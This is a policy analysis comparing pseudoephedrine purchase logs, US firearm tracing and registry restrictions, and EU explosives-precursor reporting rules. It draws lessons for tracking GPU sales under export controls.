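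Buyers also evaded the limits with false IDs. In 2012, Tennessee police discovered a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy 664 grams of pseudoephedrine over nine months. NPLEx blocked only one of their purchases. It counted purchases by ID rather than by person, so the total started at zero with each new ID.

The group could have bought that quantity under their own names without being blocked. Eight people buying 9 grams every 30 days could have collected about 648 grams in nine months. The false IDs let them buy faster and leave a misleading trail. An advisory board of drug-enforcement officials said that false entries had made prosecutors reluctant to rely on the database, and that they preferred to have officers watch the purchases in person.

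Australia's results from tracking sales are harder to interpret. Project STOP, a linked electronic system in which pharmacies record pseudoephedrine sales, began in Queensland in 2005 and expanded nationally in 2007. According to the studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, the number of labs police found in Queensland fell gradually at first, rose sharply once 90% of pharmacies had joined, and then leveled off. Arrests for producing methamphetamine didn't change significantly, but arrests for supplying it rose for at least a year.

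More lab discoveries could mean that Project STOP had failed to prevent labs or that it was helping police find them. The researchers also suggested changes in police practice, new production methods and imports as explanations. A GPU log would raise the same difficulty, because a doubling of smuggling cases after it started would not by itself show whether smuggling had increased.

### Prescription rules in Oregon and Mississippi

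Two states went beyond logging purchases and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, Oregon from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. A smurf in those states would need a doctor to prescribe the drug as well as an ID.

Lab incidents in Mississippi fell 66% from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. In Oregon, they had already fallen nearly 63% from more than 600 in 2004 before the prescription rule, and they kept falling afterwards. GAO compared Oregon with other states, using a method like that of Dobkin and colleagues. After adjusting for factors such as policing, population and distance from Mexico, it found that the rule was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of lab incidents.

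That estimate seems to overstate the rule's effect. Between 2005 and 2011, incidents fell by 76% in California and 94% in Washington, neither of which required a prescription. GAO ran a second test, comparing Oregon with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. This also suggested a reduction, but the mix matched Oregon too poorly before 2006 to estimate the size of the reduction. A 2012 study by Cunningham and colleagues found no effect in Oregon, perhaps because so few labs were left when the rule began.

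The evidence from Mississippi is stronger because the state still had many labs when its prescription rule took effect. In the review by Giommoni and colleagues, one study attributes a 50% fall in lab seizures to the rule, and another attributes a 77% fall.

Some buyers crossed state lines to avoid needing a prescription. Between October 2011 and August 2012, people with Oregon IDs made more than 30,000 purchases in neighboring states. NPLEx recorded over 172,000 purchases with Mississippi IDs in the states around Mississippi. Not all of these purchases were for meth labs, since some people with colds also wanted to avoid a doctor's appointment. Arkansas and Alabama responded with laws that made it harder for Mississippi residents to buy without a prescription.

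The rule was also hard on ordinary customers. Sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell by roughly three-quarters, from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of that medicine would have gone to meth labs, but nobody knows how much. Many patients probably switched to another remedy or went without.

Both states have since dropped the requirement. Since January 1, 2022, House Bill 2648 has allowed adults in Oregon to buy pseudoephedrine from a pharmacist by showing photo ID, and the pharmacy checks the purchase electronically. None of the 26 studies in the review measures what happened after the repeal, so it isn't clear whether the rule kept labs from returning to Oregon or imported methamphetamine had made them unnecessary.

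### Imports replaced the lost production

Dobkin and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the price of methamphetamine, which should have risen if the sales restrictions had made the drug scarce. Their estimates ranged from a fall of $1.83 per gram to a rise of $2.89, depending on the version of the model, against an average price of $49. They also found no fall in purity.

They also found no significant change in use. Surveys were too small and infrequent to track use by state and month, so the researchers used hospital records and the share of workplace drug tests that came back positive. The workplace data ended in April 2006, which limits the evidence on states that acted late, but the data were precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10% in the positive rate. Arrests for selling or possessing the drug also stayed about the same.

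The likely explanation is that Mexican producers replaced the lost US supply. Freylejer and Orr, in a 2023 study that Giommoni and colleagues summarize, estimated that the restrictions raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Imports rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in the areas closest to the Mexican border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away. This substitution offset 62% to 83% of the price increase that the restrictions would otherwise have caused.

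A GPU log would need to reduce the illicit supply, which the pseudoephedrine rules failed to do. Closing a home lab protects the neighbors even if users buy imported methamphetamine instead, but a smuggled GPU does no comparable damage to the town where it was bought. Export controls aim to reduce the total computing power that reaches a forbidden user, so a log would achieve little if smugglers stopped using shops in Ohio and got the same chips through Malaysia.

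Smugglers can't replace GPUs as easily as drug traffickers replaced home-made methamphetamine, because only a few factories can make advanced chips. But they don't need a new factory if they can divert existing products from elsewhere. A limit on retail purchases also would not affect the large server orders that make up most of the known smuggling.

Controls closer to the source had larger effects on the drug market. In mid-1995, the US government cut off a major supply of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions fell by half. But the price returned to its earlier level in four months, and purity and admissions had nearly done so within 18 months.

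Giommoni and colleagues see a similar pattern across the 37 measures in their review. They count 7 of the 25 retail measures as effective, compared with 5 of the 10 wholesale measures and both cases in which authorities shut down a company diverting chemicals. The numbers are small and the studies used different outcomes, so the success rates are only a rough guide. The rates differ because large producers didn't get their ingredients from pharmacies, so pharmacy rules could not stop them.

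## Firearms: serial-number records kept by dealers

American gun records identify the individual gun as well as the buyer, unlike pseudoephedrine logs, which identify only the buyer and not the individual box. This is possible because licensed makers and importers put a serial number on every gun and each licensed seller records it. Nobody keeps all of these records in one searchable place. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, dealers keep them in their own shops, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks about one gun at a time.

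### The dealer's book and Form 4473

Licensed US gun dealers keep an acquisition and disposition book, a ledger of guns coming in and going out. When a gun arrives, the dealer records the date, the supplier, and the gun's maker, model, caliber and serial number. After selling it, the dealer adds the date of sale and the buyer's details to the same line.

Marta also fills in ATF's Form 4473. She gives her name, address and date of birth, states that she is the actual buyer, and answers questions about anything that would bar her from owning a gun, such as a felony conviction. A false answer is a crime. The dealer checks her photo ID, adds the serial number, and requests a background check from the FBI or a state agency. According to ATF, the form is meant to keep guns from people barred from having them and to preserve a record for tracing.

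The background check can stop the sale if Marta is legally barred from buying a gun, but the number of guns she already has doesn't affect the result. Federal law sets no limit on how many she can buy.

### Tracing one pistol

Two years later, police in Cleveland find the pistol in a car. GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016) describes how they would trace it:

1. The police send the maker's name and the serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia, usually through a website called eTrace.
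2. The center's computers look for the serial number in records that ATF already holds, such as reports of multiple sales. A match may give the buyer's name at once.
3. If there is no match, an analyst asks the maker which wholesaler received the pistol.
4. The analyst asks the wholesaler, which names the shop in Dayton.
5. The shop finds the serial number in its book and gives the analyst Marta's name. The law allows each company 24 hours to answer.
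6. If one of these companies has closed, the analyst searches an archive of closed dealers' records instead.
7. ATF sends Marta's name to the Cleveland police, who still have to find out how the pistol got from her to the car.

Each company needs to know only where it got each gun and where it sent it. If every company in a GPU's supply chain recorded serial numbers and had to answer requests for those records within a day, export-control officials could trace a card to its first buyer without a central chip registry.

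Most gun traces succeed. The following figures come from ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), with the percentages calculated from them:

| Fiscal year | Traces | Traces that identified a buyer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 350,063 | 210,312 | 60% |
| 2020 | 469,842 | 333,325 | 71% |
| 2021 | 528,058 | 394,658 | 75% |
| 2024 | 614,995 | 464,325 | 76% |

ATF identified another 477,401 buyers in fiscal 2025 and 228,812 in the first half of fiscal 2026. It has generally estimated that an urgent trace takes about a day and a routine one takes one to two weeks.

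A successful trace does not mean that the gun was used in a crime, because police also trace guns they have simply found (Asher, 2026, *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*). Nearly 10% of traces relate to a violent crime and 7% to a drug offense.

A trace also shows the time between a gun's sale and its recovery, which ATF calls "time-to-crime". A short interval suggests that the buyer may have passed the gun on quickly. About 19% of guns traced in 2017 had been sold less than a year earlier, rising to 32% in 2021. An RTX 5090 found in Shenzhen a month after its sale in Ohio would be suspicious for the same reason.

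A trace can't start until someone has read the serial number. Police in the United States recover hundreds of thousands of guns a year, while a smuggled GPU may spend its working life in a Chinese data center that no American official can enter. Foreign cooperation would help in some places. By 2016, police agencies in 42 other countries had access to eTrace. Customs officers in Malaysia or Singapore could similarly send in the serial numbers of GPUs they intercept, but China has little reason to help.

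### How Congress barred a central registry

In 1978, ATF proposed that dealers report most of their transactions every quarter, without the names and addresses of retail buyers. Opponents still saw the reports as the beginning of national gun registration, and Congress stopped the plan by forbidding ATF to spend money on "consolidating or centralizing" dealers' records. Congress renewed this ban, known as the appropriations rider, every year until making it permanent in November 2011.

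The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) sets out the rider and three other bans:

- The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 forbids new rules that would require dealers to send their records to a government facility, or that would set up a registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales.
- The Brady Act of 1993, which created the background-check system, forbids the government to build a gun registry from its records, except for people who may not legally have a gun.
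- A spending provision dating from fiscal 2004 requires the FBI to destroy identifying information about approved buyers within 24 hours.

Congress has long accepted a central registry for a few especially dangerous weapons. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, ATF registers privately held machine guns, short-barreled shotguns and silencers. A GPU law could similarly create a central registry for data-center chips and have shops keep the records for gaming cards.

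The registry bans apply only to guns, so they would not prevent Congress from creating a chip registry. They do show how strongly people can react to a modest proposal. ATF's 1978 proposal did not ask for buyers' names, but the ban that followed still applies to the agency nearly fifty years later.

### The closed-dealer archive

Despite these bans, ATF receives many dealers' records. A dealer that closes without a successor must send its books and forms to ATF within 30 days. Without them, a trace would fail whenever it reached a shop that no longer existed. In fiscal 2015, ATF used these records to complete 134,226 of its 372,992 traces.

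ATF deliberately makes closed dealers' records hard to search. Staff scan paper records as images without converting them to text, and they turn any electronic files dealers send into unsearchable images too. A 1996 spending law, which later became permanent, forbids ATF from retrieving these records electronically by name.

To find the pistol, an analyst looks up the dealer's license number, picks the batch of images covering the likely dates, and reads through them, sometimes thousands of pages. At the time of GAO's audit, ATF had also indexed about 1% of the records by serial number. There would be no index entry under Marta's name, so an analyst could not use it to look up what guns she owned.

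*ATF handcuffed by archaic records system* (Mone, 2023) presents the agency's records system as an obstacle to police work. The system also protects privacy, because it makes permitted searches slow and a search for one person's guns almost impossible. A GPU archive could protect privacy with less delay if its software allowed only searches for a single serial number. People would then have to trust that nobody would change the software to allow other searches.

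### Voluntary electronic access

Makers, importers and wholesalers can give ATF a faster way to search their records by joining Access 2000. ATF introduced the system in 1995 at the industry's request, when some companies were receiving more than 100 trace requests a day. Each participating company copies its sales records to a server on its own premises. ATF's analysts can search that server through a website, but only by exact serial number and only one company at a time. The company still owns the data and can withdraw from the system.

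In April 2016, 35 companies were taking part, and their servers covered about 290 million guns. Analysts used the system to complete 130,982 traces in fiscal 2015, nearly as many as with the closed-dealer archive. The companies GAO interviewed liked the system because it saved staff time.

Access 2000 generally excludes retailers, so ATF still has to contact the shop to learn who bought the gun. The same arrangement could work for GPUs, with Nvidia and its distributors letting officials search by serial number to find the shop, and the shop keeping the customers' names.

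### Reports of multiple sales

Dealers must also report to ATF when one unlicensed buyer gets two or more handguns from them within five business days. Unlike the archive, these reports are searchable by the buyer's name. In May 2016, ATF's system held about 3.8 million of these reports, covering nearly 9 million guns.

The threshold is easy to avoid. Each dealer counts only its own sales, as with separate pseudoephedrine logs. Marta could therefore buy one pistol at each of five shops in a day without triggering a report. She could also avoid a report by waiting until the following week to buy a second pistol from the first shop.

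ATF's policy is to delete the buyer's name after two years if the gun has not been traced. However, it keeps a scan of the original report indefinitely, and staff at the tracing center can still look up the name in that scan.

In 2011, ATF extended multiple-sale reporting to some rifles to reduce smuggling to Mexico. Demand Letter 3 requires dealers and pawnbrokers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas to report when someone buys two or more semiautomatic rifles within five business days, if the rifles take a detachable magazine and are larger than .22 caliber.

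The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade group, and two Arizona dealers sued, arguing that ATF had no authority to demand these reports and was starting a registry. In *NSSF v. Jones* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments. The 1986 Act allows the government to require dealers, by letter, to submit information from the records they must keep. The court considered the demand far from a national registry because the letter went to only about 7% of licensees and covered few of their sales.

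Two other appeals courts upheld the letter. One of them, the Tenth Circuit, reasoned that collecting a limited set of facts was not the same as "consolidating or centralizing" dealers' records. It added that Congress had authorized such letters after it first passed the spending ban and could not have meant to forbid what it was authorizing. ATF's 2026 record-keeping proposal treats the rifle reports as a continuing requirement.

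The courts relied heavily on how narrow the demand was. A GPU rule that covered only repeat buyers of a few controlled cards would resemble the rifle letter, while a duty to report every graphics card sale would be much closer to what Congress rejected for guns in 1978.

### Two audits and two breaches

GAO has audited ATF's compliance with these restrictions twice. GAO's *Federal Firearms Licensee Data* (1996) examined the archive of closed dealers' records, then on microfilm, and the multiple-sale reports, and found that the design of both complied with the law.

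GAO disagreed with ATF about what the spending ban meant. ATF had argued that the ban stopped it from imposing new reporting duties but not from reorganizing information it already had. GAO thought this reading was too narrow, and that ATF could combine records only as part of a specific legal duty and within the purposes of the Gun Control Act. ATF accepted that interpretation. GAO also found that ATF had not fully carried out its policy of deleting buyers' names from the multiple-sale system. ATF said it had fixed this.

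In its 2016 audit, GAO counted 25 ATF data systems related to firearms, 16 of which held information on retail buyers. It examined four of them closely and found two breaches of the spending ban.

Under Access 2000, ATF searched participating companies' electronic records by serial number. When a company closed, ATF put its records on a server at the tracing center and continued to search them. The server had received records from eight companies since 2000. Searching them was faster than reading scanned pages, but ATF had no legal authority to keep them in this form. Officials conceded that they could have reconfigured the server to search every field, including buyers' names. ATF moved the records into its archive of scanned images and deleted the searchable copies in March 2016.

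The other breach came from an ATF program near the Mexican border. Between 2007 and 2009, inspectors visiting sellers of used guns, mostly pawnbrokers, copied down the serial numbers of models popular with drug cartels. ATF entered 11,693 guns in a database meant for guns linked to criminal investigations. The entries were not supposed to include buyers' names, but ATF's lawyers and GAO concluded that ATF needed a specific legal basis even for the serial numbers. The lawyers, who had not reviewed the program before it began, had it stopped in 2009, but the data stayed in the system until March 2016.

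GAO also found that ATF was again failing to delete names on time. ATF still had 10,041 names in its multiple-sale system that its own policy required it to remove, and it had deleted others almost ten years late. Some of the delay occurred because ATF had paused deletions for lawsuits and requests from Congress. A software defect also let any ATF agent with eTrace access print buyers' names from the investigations database, up to 500 records at a time. ATF had known about the defect since 2008, and it kept no log that could show whether anyone had misused it.

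The ATF breaches seem to have resulted from attempts to trace guns faster, poor communication and neglected software. GAO did not find that ATF had built a secret list of gun owners. A GPU registry could fail in the same ways, so its designers should automate deletion and record every search from the start.

### Whether the archive is already a registry

In a letter to ATF, Cloud (2025), a Republican congressman from Texas, called the agency's archive of records from closed dealers an "illegal gun registry". He raised the issue again in the fall of 2026, when *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun Database Right Now* (Vespa, 2026) put the archive at 1.4 billion records.

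The growth of ATF's archive of records from closed dealers gives critics some support. ATF had about 297 million images in May 2016 and 1.3 billion in June 2025. It received about 6.8 million records a month in fiscal 2025, up from 1.9 million at the time of the 2016 audit. Every dealer that closes without a successor adds to the total. If ATF keeps every record indefinitely, the archive will eventually include much of the information that a national registry would need.

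Software that can read scanned pages could make the archive searchable. Gun owners therefore depend on the law, and on ATF obeying it, to keep the archive from becoming a registry. The 2016 breaches give them reason to doubt that this protection is enough. Similar fears have fueled opposition to a special payment-card code for gun shops.

Parsons (2026), however, points out that ATF can't search the archive by name and that four laws forbid a registry (*ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, on a website run by the gun-control group Everytown). GAO found in 2016 that the archive complied with the spending ban. ATF also knows less than the number of images suggests. One gun can take up several pages, one page can list several guns, and many of the buyers will have since sold their guns or moved.

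Dealers still in business keep their own records, so Cloud was wrong to write that ATF now has a complete record of every firearm sold since 2002.

The archive doesn't currently work as a registry. ATF would have to read an enormous number of pages to list the gun owners in Dayton or the guns that Marta owns. But turning the archive into a registry would be much easier than building one from nothing, which worries many of the critics.

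### How long dealers and ATF keep the records

Dealers originally had to keep their records for as long as they were in business. In 1985, ATF let them discard sales records after 20 years. A rule that took effect in August 2022 again required them to keep all records until they closed.

On May 6, 2026, ATF proposed limiting record retention to either 20 or 30 years, both for dealers and for the closed-dealer archive, where it estimates that 500 million images are more than 20 years old. Makers and importers would still keep their acquisition records permanently, since these rarely identify a gun's final owner. The public could comment until August 4, and the rule was still a proposal when Parsons wrote about it on September 22. ATF's record retention was also the subject of a House Oversight hearing in November (Knighton, 2026, *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning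 Facts*).

ATF argues that old records are becoming less useful. Records more than 20 years old accounted for 25% of successful traces in 2015 but only 11% in 2024. The agency also wants to reduce storage costs and ease fears about a registry. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026) strongly opposes the proposed rule because it would require ATF to destroy millions of records useful for tracing.

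The percentages make the decline in use look larger than it was. The number of successful traces that needed a record more than 20 years old fell only from 55,036 to 49,920, while traces of newer guns rose sharply. For records more than 30 years old, the number rose from 23,135 to 29,377. ATF's own figures show that traces using archive records more than 20 years old increased from 41,652 in 2011 to 50,869 in 2025, although ATF states that there are now fewer.

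The proposal might cause fewer failed traces than the 50,000 a year that ATF's analysis and Parsons suggest. The retention period for archived records would start when ATF received them, not when the dealer sold the gun. If Marta's dealer sold her the pistol in 2005 and closed in 2020, ATF could keep the record until 2040 even under the 20-year option.

Letting open dealers discard old records would probably matter less. Before 2022, when they could do this, very few traces failed as a result (1,349 of 528,058 in 2021). Nearly all the old records that ATF now uses successfully seem to come from the archive.

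GPU sales records could be deleted much sooner than gun records without losing many useful leads. AI chips lose much of their value within several years as faster ones arrive. Even for guns, which can work for a century, 53% of successful traces in 2024 used records less than five years old.

### Where the chain breaks

A trace normally ends with the first retail buyer. If Marta later sells her pistol to a neighbor, federal law doesn't require either of them to record the sale, although some states require private sales to go through a dealer. If the neighbor trades the pistol in at a pawnshop, the pawnshop has to log it. But the maker and wholesaler can't know that, so the trace still leads to the Dayton shop and to Marta. ATF tried to close this gap with its border program.

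Two of ATF's 2026 proposals concern private sales. One covers private sellers who voluntarily ask a dealer to run a background check on the buyer. In most cases, the dealer would have to keep the form for only 90 days, because ATF thinks longer retention would discourage people from asking. The other would remove several tests for deciding when someone who repeatedly resells guns counts as a dealer, according to PolicyRisk's *ATF Backtracks* (2026). People who then did not need a license would not have to keep a dealer's records.

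The lack of records for private resales could be a more serious gap for GPUs than for guns. Gamers often sell their old cards when they upgrade, and a smuggler could buy used cards through online marketplaces without appearing in any shop's log. Scher and Thiergart's proposed registry would require an update at every resale, which the federal gun system has never achieved.

When a straw purchaser buys a gun for someone else, the form names the purchaser instead of the person who wants the gun. The leading case is *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski, a former police officer in Virginia, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle in Pennsylvania because he expected a police discount. The uncle sent him a check for $400. Abramski stated on Form 4473 that he was the actual buyer, then transferred the pistol to his uncle through a licensed dealer in Pennsylvania, who ran a background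 check.

Both men could legally own guns, so Abramski argued that his false answer made no difference. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. The majority reasoned that the law depends on dealers checking and recording the person who is really getting the gun, and would be easy to evade if that person could send somebody else to the counter. The dissenters thought that the statute covered only the person at the counter, and that Congress had not made it a crime to buy a gun for another lawful owner. Since 2022, a separate federal law has set a penalty of up to 15 years in prison for buying a gun for someone the buyer knows is barred from having one.

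Micro Center's declaration includes a similar promise about straw purchases. *Abramski* concerned false statements in records that the gun laws require, so it doesn't apply to that promise. A GPU law would need its own penalty for false declarations, and would have to specify whether a parent buying a card for a child is a straw purchaser.

ATF also keeps a watch list of guns linked to its investigations, including guns bought by suspected straw purchasers. When police recover and trace one of these guns, the tracing center notifies the agent who flagged it. About 175,000 guns were on the list in May 2016, and 23,227 had been linked to a trace. Nvidia could check cards that arrive for warranty repairs against a similar list of serial numbers.

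Other traces fail because of missing or poor records. The police may copy the serial number wrongly, or a dealer may have lost its record book. Of the eight Access 2000 companies that had closed, two were importers that sent ATF only their backup disks and invoices. Home-made guns may have no serial number, since federal law generally doesn't require people to mark guns they make for their own use. Few people could make an advanced GPU at home, but a smuggler could peel off a serial-number sticker.

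### Evidence on trafficking

It is hard to tell whether tracing reduces gun trafficking, because every state has the same federal tracing system, so there is no obvious comparison group. The number of traces is not a good measure of trafficking either, because it rises when police trace more of the guns they recover, even if trafficking stays the same.

Some of the best evidence comes from a shop near Milwaukee that, in the late 1990s, sold more than half of the guns that the city's police recovered soon after their sale. In May 1999, after trace data had publicly identified it as a leading source of crime guns, the shop announced that it would stop selling small, cheap handguns. *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2006) found that the number of newly sold guns recovered from crimes in Milwaukee then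 fell by 44%.

In 2003, Congress restricted the release of trace data through the Tiahrt Amendment, a provision in a spending bill. A 2012 study by Webster and colleagues found that the number of guns passing quickly from one shop to criminals roughly tripled after the restrictions began. The evidence comes from only that shop, and other things changed at the time, but it suggests that traces can reduce trafficking when they put pressure on a careless seller, even without a prosecution.

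The amendment remains controversial. Diaz (2026) reports in *Gun control group sues ATF over records release* that the gun-control group Brady sued ATF for refusing to release information about the largest sellers of crime guns. By contrast, the House Oversight Committee accuses ATF of violating the amendment in the past in *Second Amendment Must be Safeguarded Against Overreach* (2026).

The case for multiple-sale reports is mostly indirect. Koper (2005), in *Purchase of Multiple Firearms as a Risk Factor for Criminal Gun Use*, studied handgun sales in Maryland and found that guns bought several at a time were more likely to turn up in crime. The reports therefore direct attention to riskier sales, but that doesn't prove they prevent trafficking. They helped ATF complete only 15,164 traces in fiscal 2015, about 4% of that year's total.

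The evidence about limiting purchases is more direct. In July 1993, Virginia began restricting most buyers to one handgun a month. *Effects of Limiting Handgun Purchases on Interstate Transfer of Firearms* (Weil and Knox, 1996) examined guns that southeastern dealers had sold and police later recovered in five northeastern states. Virginia dealers had sold 35% of those bought before the limit took effect but only 16% of those bought afterward.

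The limit seems to have made Virginia less attractive to traffickers. However, the study measured Virginia's share of the guns, not the total number reaching the Northeast, so some traffickers may have switched to Georgia or the Carolinas. If one state limited GPU purchases, buyers could likewise switch to another state.

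## Explosives precursors: reports of suspicious sales

Sellers of guns and pseudoephedrine in the United States record nearly every customer. European sellers of explosives precursors (chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into home-made bombs) record far fewer, but they must notice when a customer seems suspicious and tell the authorities within a day.

The rules come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), which has applied since February 1, 2021. The European Parliament approved it by 616 votes to 7, according to its *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019). The vote followed a series of attacks involving home-made explosives that killed at least 195 people between November 2015 and May 2017, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), although gunmen caused most of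 the deaths in Paris.

### Restricted and reportable chemicals

The Regulation has two lists, with nine substances on each when the EU adopted it. A substance on the first list is "restricted" above a set concentration, which means that members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use it unless their country offers licenses. Substances on the second list are only "reportable". Anyone can buy them at any strength, and the seller has no general duty to ask for a name. These examples show the range:

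| Substance | Public can buy freely | Public can buy with a license, where offered |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen peroxide | Up to 12% | Up to 35% |
| Nitromethane | Up to 16% | Any strength |
| Sodium chlorate | Up to 40% | Nothing stronger |
| Acetone (reportable) | Any strength | No license needed |

Sellers must report suspicious purchases of anything on either list. This includes weak solutions of the restricted chemicals, because a buyer may be able to extract the chemical. The main exemption is for mixtures of more than five ingredients that contain less than 1% of each listed chemical, which covers many household products.

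A two-tier system could also suit GPUs. Shops could check the identity of everyone who buys an RTX 5090, which is above the US export threshold. For the RTX 5080, which is below it, they could report only suspicious purchases. A shop would then report an order for 60 RTX 5080s, but a gamer buying one would not have to show ID.

### Selling to a member of the public

Suppose Marta Lind moves to Europe and wants 20% hydrogen peroxide to bleach an old table. If her country bans sales to the public, the shop has to refuse. If the country allows sales to people with a license, she first has to apply to the authorities for one. They consider why she needs it, whether a weaker product would do, how she will store it and whether she has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt her purpose. A license lasts at most three years and can be limited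 to one purchase.

The clerk checks Marta's ID and license and writes the amount she is buying on the license. The shop must keep a record of the sale for 18 months and show it to inspectors or police on request. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) list her name and the numbers of both documents as the minimum for this record. The shop doesn't need to copy either document.

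Writing the amount on the license lets the next shop see what Marta has already bought. NPLEx does this for pseudoephedrine with a pooled database, but here the buyer carries the record. This protects privacy better than a database, since no company or agency needs to keep a record of everyone's purchases. However, it relies on every seller to fill in the license, and buyers could get around it with a forged or replacement license, just as they got around NPLEx with false IDs.

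If Marta orders online, the seller should ask for scans of both documents before delivery. The courier then checks her ID and may hand the package only to her. The seller remains responsible even if the courier does the checking.

Licensing moves the hardest judgment from a shop clerk to an official who can check criminal records and take time to decide. Requiring a license would be excessive for someone buying one gaming card but might be reasonable for a private buyer who wants dozens. Such buyers are rare, so few people would need to apply.

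### Selling to a business

Businesses don't need a license for restricted chemicals. Before selling to one, the supplier has to ask for:

- proof of identity from the person acting for the company
- the company's trade, name, address and tax or registration number
- what the company will use the chemical for

The supplier then has to judge whether the stated use fits the buyer's trade. A translation agency, for example, has no obvious reason to buy strong acid. If the supplier has reasonable doubts about the purpose, it may refuse the sale and must report the transaction. The supplier keeps the buyer's answers for 18 months.

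Sellers can collect this information on an optional form, the "customer's statement". In it, the customer also promises to use the chemical only as stated and to pass it on only to buyers who make a similar declaration. Micro Center's form has similar questions about the user and the purpose, but EU law also requires the seller to assess the answers.

The European Commission advises checking that a buyer represents the company. It gives the example of a student who knows the university's address and tax number and sounds like a professional, but probably has no authority to buy on the university's behalf.

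A supplier can skip the questions if it has verified the customer within the past year and the new order is not significantly different from earlier ones. A much larger quantity, a new delivery address or a different method of payment would require a fresh check. Regular customers therefore don't have to repeat the same form, and suppliers can focus on changes that might mean someone has taken over an account or started buying for somebody else.

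These rules are more relevant to known GPU smuggling than the rules for private buyers are, because most of the documented volume went through companies. A server maker could ask the same questions and repeat them when a customer that usually orders 20 servers wants 2,000. But checking whether the intended use fits the customer's business is harder for GPUs, because almost any technology company can plausibly say it wants to run AI models, while few companies outside certain trades can explain an order for concentrated acid.

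### How sellers are supposed to notice

A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the chemical is for making illegal explosives. The European Union's warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or combination of chemicals, refuses to show ID, or insists on paying with a lot of cash. The Commission's guidelines add customers who seem nervous, turn down a weaker product that would work, or ask for odd packaging or delivery.

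A single sign can be enough to justify a report, but none automatically requires one. The Commission withholds part of its guidance on suspicious behavior from the public. That makes sense, since a buyer who knows the signs can prepare a cover story, but it leaves many of the small shops that rely on the public version with less guidance.

Sellers have 24 hours to report a transaction, starting when they decide that it is suspicious. A seller who never finds a transaction suspicious therefore never misses the deadline. The Regulation therefore also requires sellers to have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions. An inspector can check whether a shop has trained its staff more easily than prove what a clerk thought about one customer.

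The Commission suggests simple procedures, such as putting up a poster of warning signs out of customers' sight or placing the chemicals in an aisle that staff can watch. Larger sellers can use software to search for risky combinations and for small purchases by one customer that add up to a large amount. They can also review past sales every week or month. A trained person should check what the software flags.

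Software can link a customer's purchases only if they share a recorded detail, such as an account, a delivery address or a card number. A reporting system therefore still depends partly on sales records, even when the law does not require shops to create them. A buyer who pays cash at several shops could avoid this kind of detection.

A report can include the customer's name if the seller knows it, along with a physical description, security video and the make and registration of the customer's car. These details can help police find a customer who gave no name. Staff who feel threatened can complete the sale and report it afterwards, much as a pharmacist can override a block in NPLEx.

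When few customers are dangerous, most reports of suspicious sales can be false alarms. Suppose a chain sells 100,000 GPUs a year, one per customer, and 100 of the buyers are smugglers. If staff report 30% of the smugglers and 1% of the other customers, officials will receive 30 useful reports and 999 false alarms, so about 97% of the people reported will be innocent. Reports about large orders would probably include a smaller share of false alarms, since few innocent customers want hundreds of GPUs.

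The Commission warns that sellers must not apply the warning signs in a discriminatory way. GPU shops would find this difficult because the export controls mainly target China, so clerks might treat a Chinese name or accent as suspicious and report students and engineers who only want a gaming PC. Warning signs based on quantity, payment and delivery carry less of this risk than signs based on how a customer looks or behaves.

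The proposed US Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, which is probably a higher standard than the EU's "reasonable grounds" for suspicion. The US test would produce fewer false alarms, but an exporter that merely found an order strange might not have to report it.

### Online marketplaces

Sites that host other companies' sales must inform sellers about the rules, help them check buyers' documents, and report suspicious transactions within the same 24 hours. For example, a site could provide a tool for checking whether a license is genuine, or a button for sellers to flag a buyer.

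However, the seller is still responsible for verifying the customer. The European Commission says marketplaces have no general duty to monitor everything on their sites and should not be liable for a transaction they missed if their detection procedures were reasonable.

An online marketplace can detect patterns that a single shop can't. If someone buys one GPU from each of 40 sellers on the same site, each seller receives one ordinary order, and only the site has records of all 40. Used cards are also sold through these sites, so requiring the sites to report suspicious sales could cover some of the resales that a shop's purchase log would miss. A GPU law would have to state whether it covered private people selling their old cards as well as businesses.

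### National differences and the British system

The Regulation replaced looser rules from 2013, which let each country choose whether to ban, license or register sales to the public. Criminals reportedly looked for chemicals in countries with weaker restrictions (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209*, 2018). Countries can now choose only between a ban and licenses.

The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists bans in 16 of the 27 EU countries, including France, Italy and Poland, and licensing in eight others, although Portugal licenses only one substance and Slovakia three. For Austria, Germany and Spain, it cites the national laws without specifying whether they use a ban or licensing.

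Reports also go to different places. In Austria, they go to a precursor center in the criminal intelligence service's drug-crime office. Germany has a separate police contact point in each of its 16 states. A shop in Bavaria and another in Hesse could report the same customer to different offices, and the police would notice only if those offices shared their reports. When the Commission surveyed companies and authorities before the 2019 reform, 79% thought that sharing more information across borders would do a lot to prevent misuse, compared with 52% for a ban.

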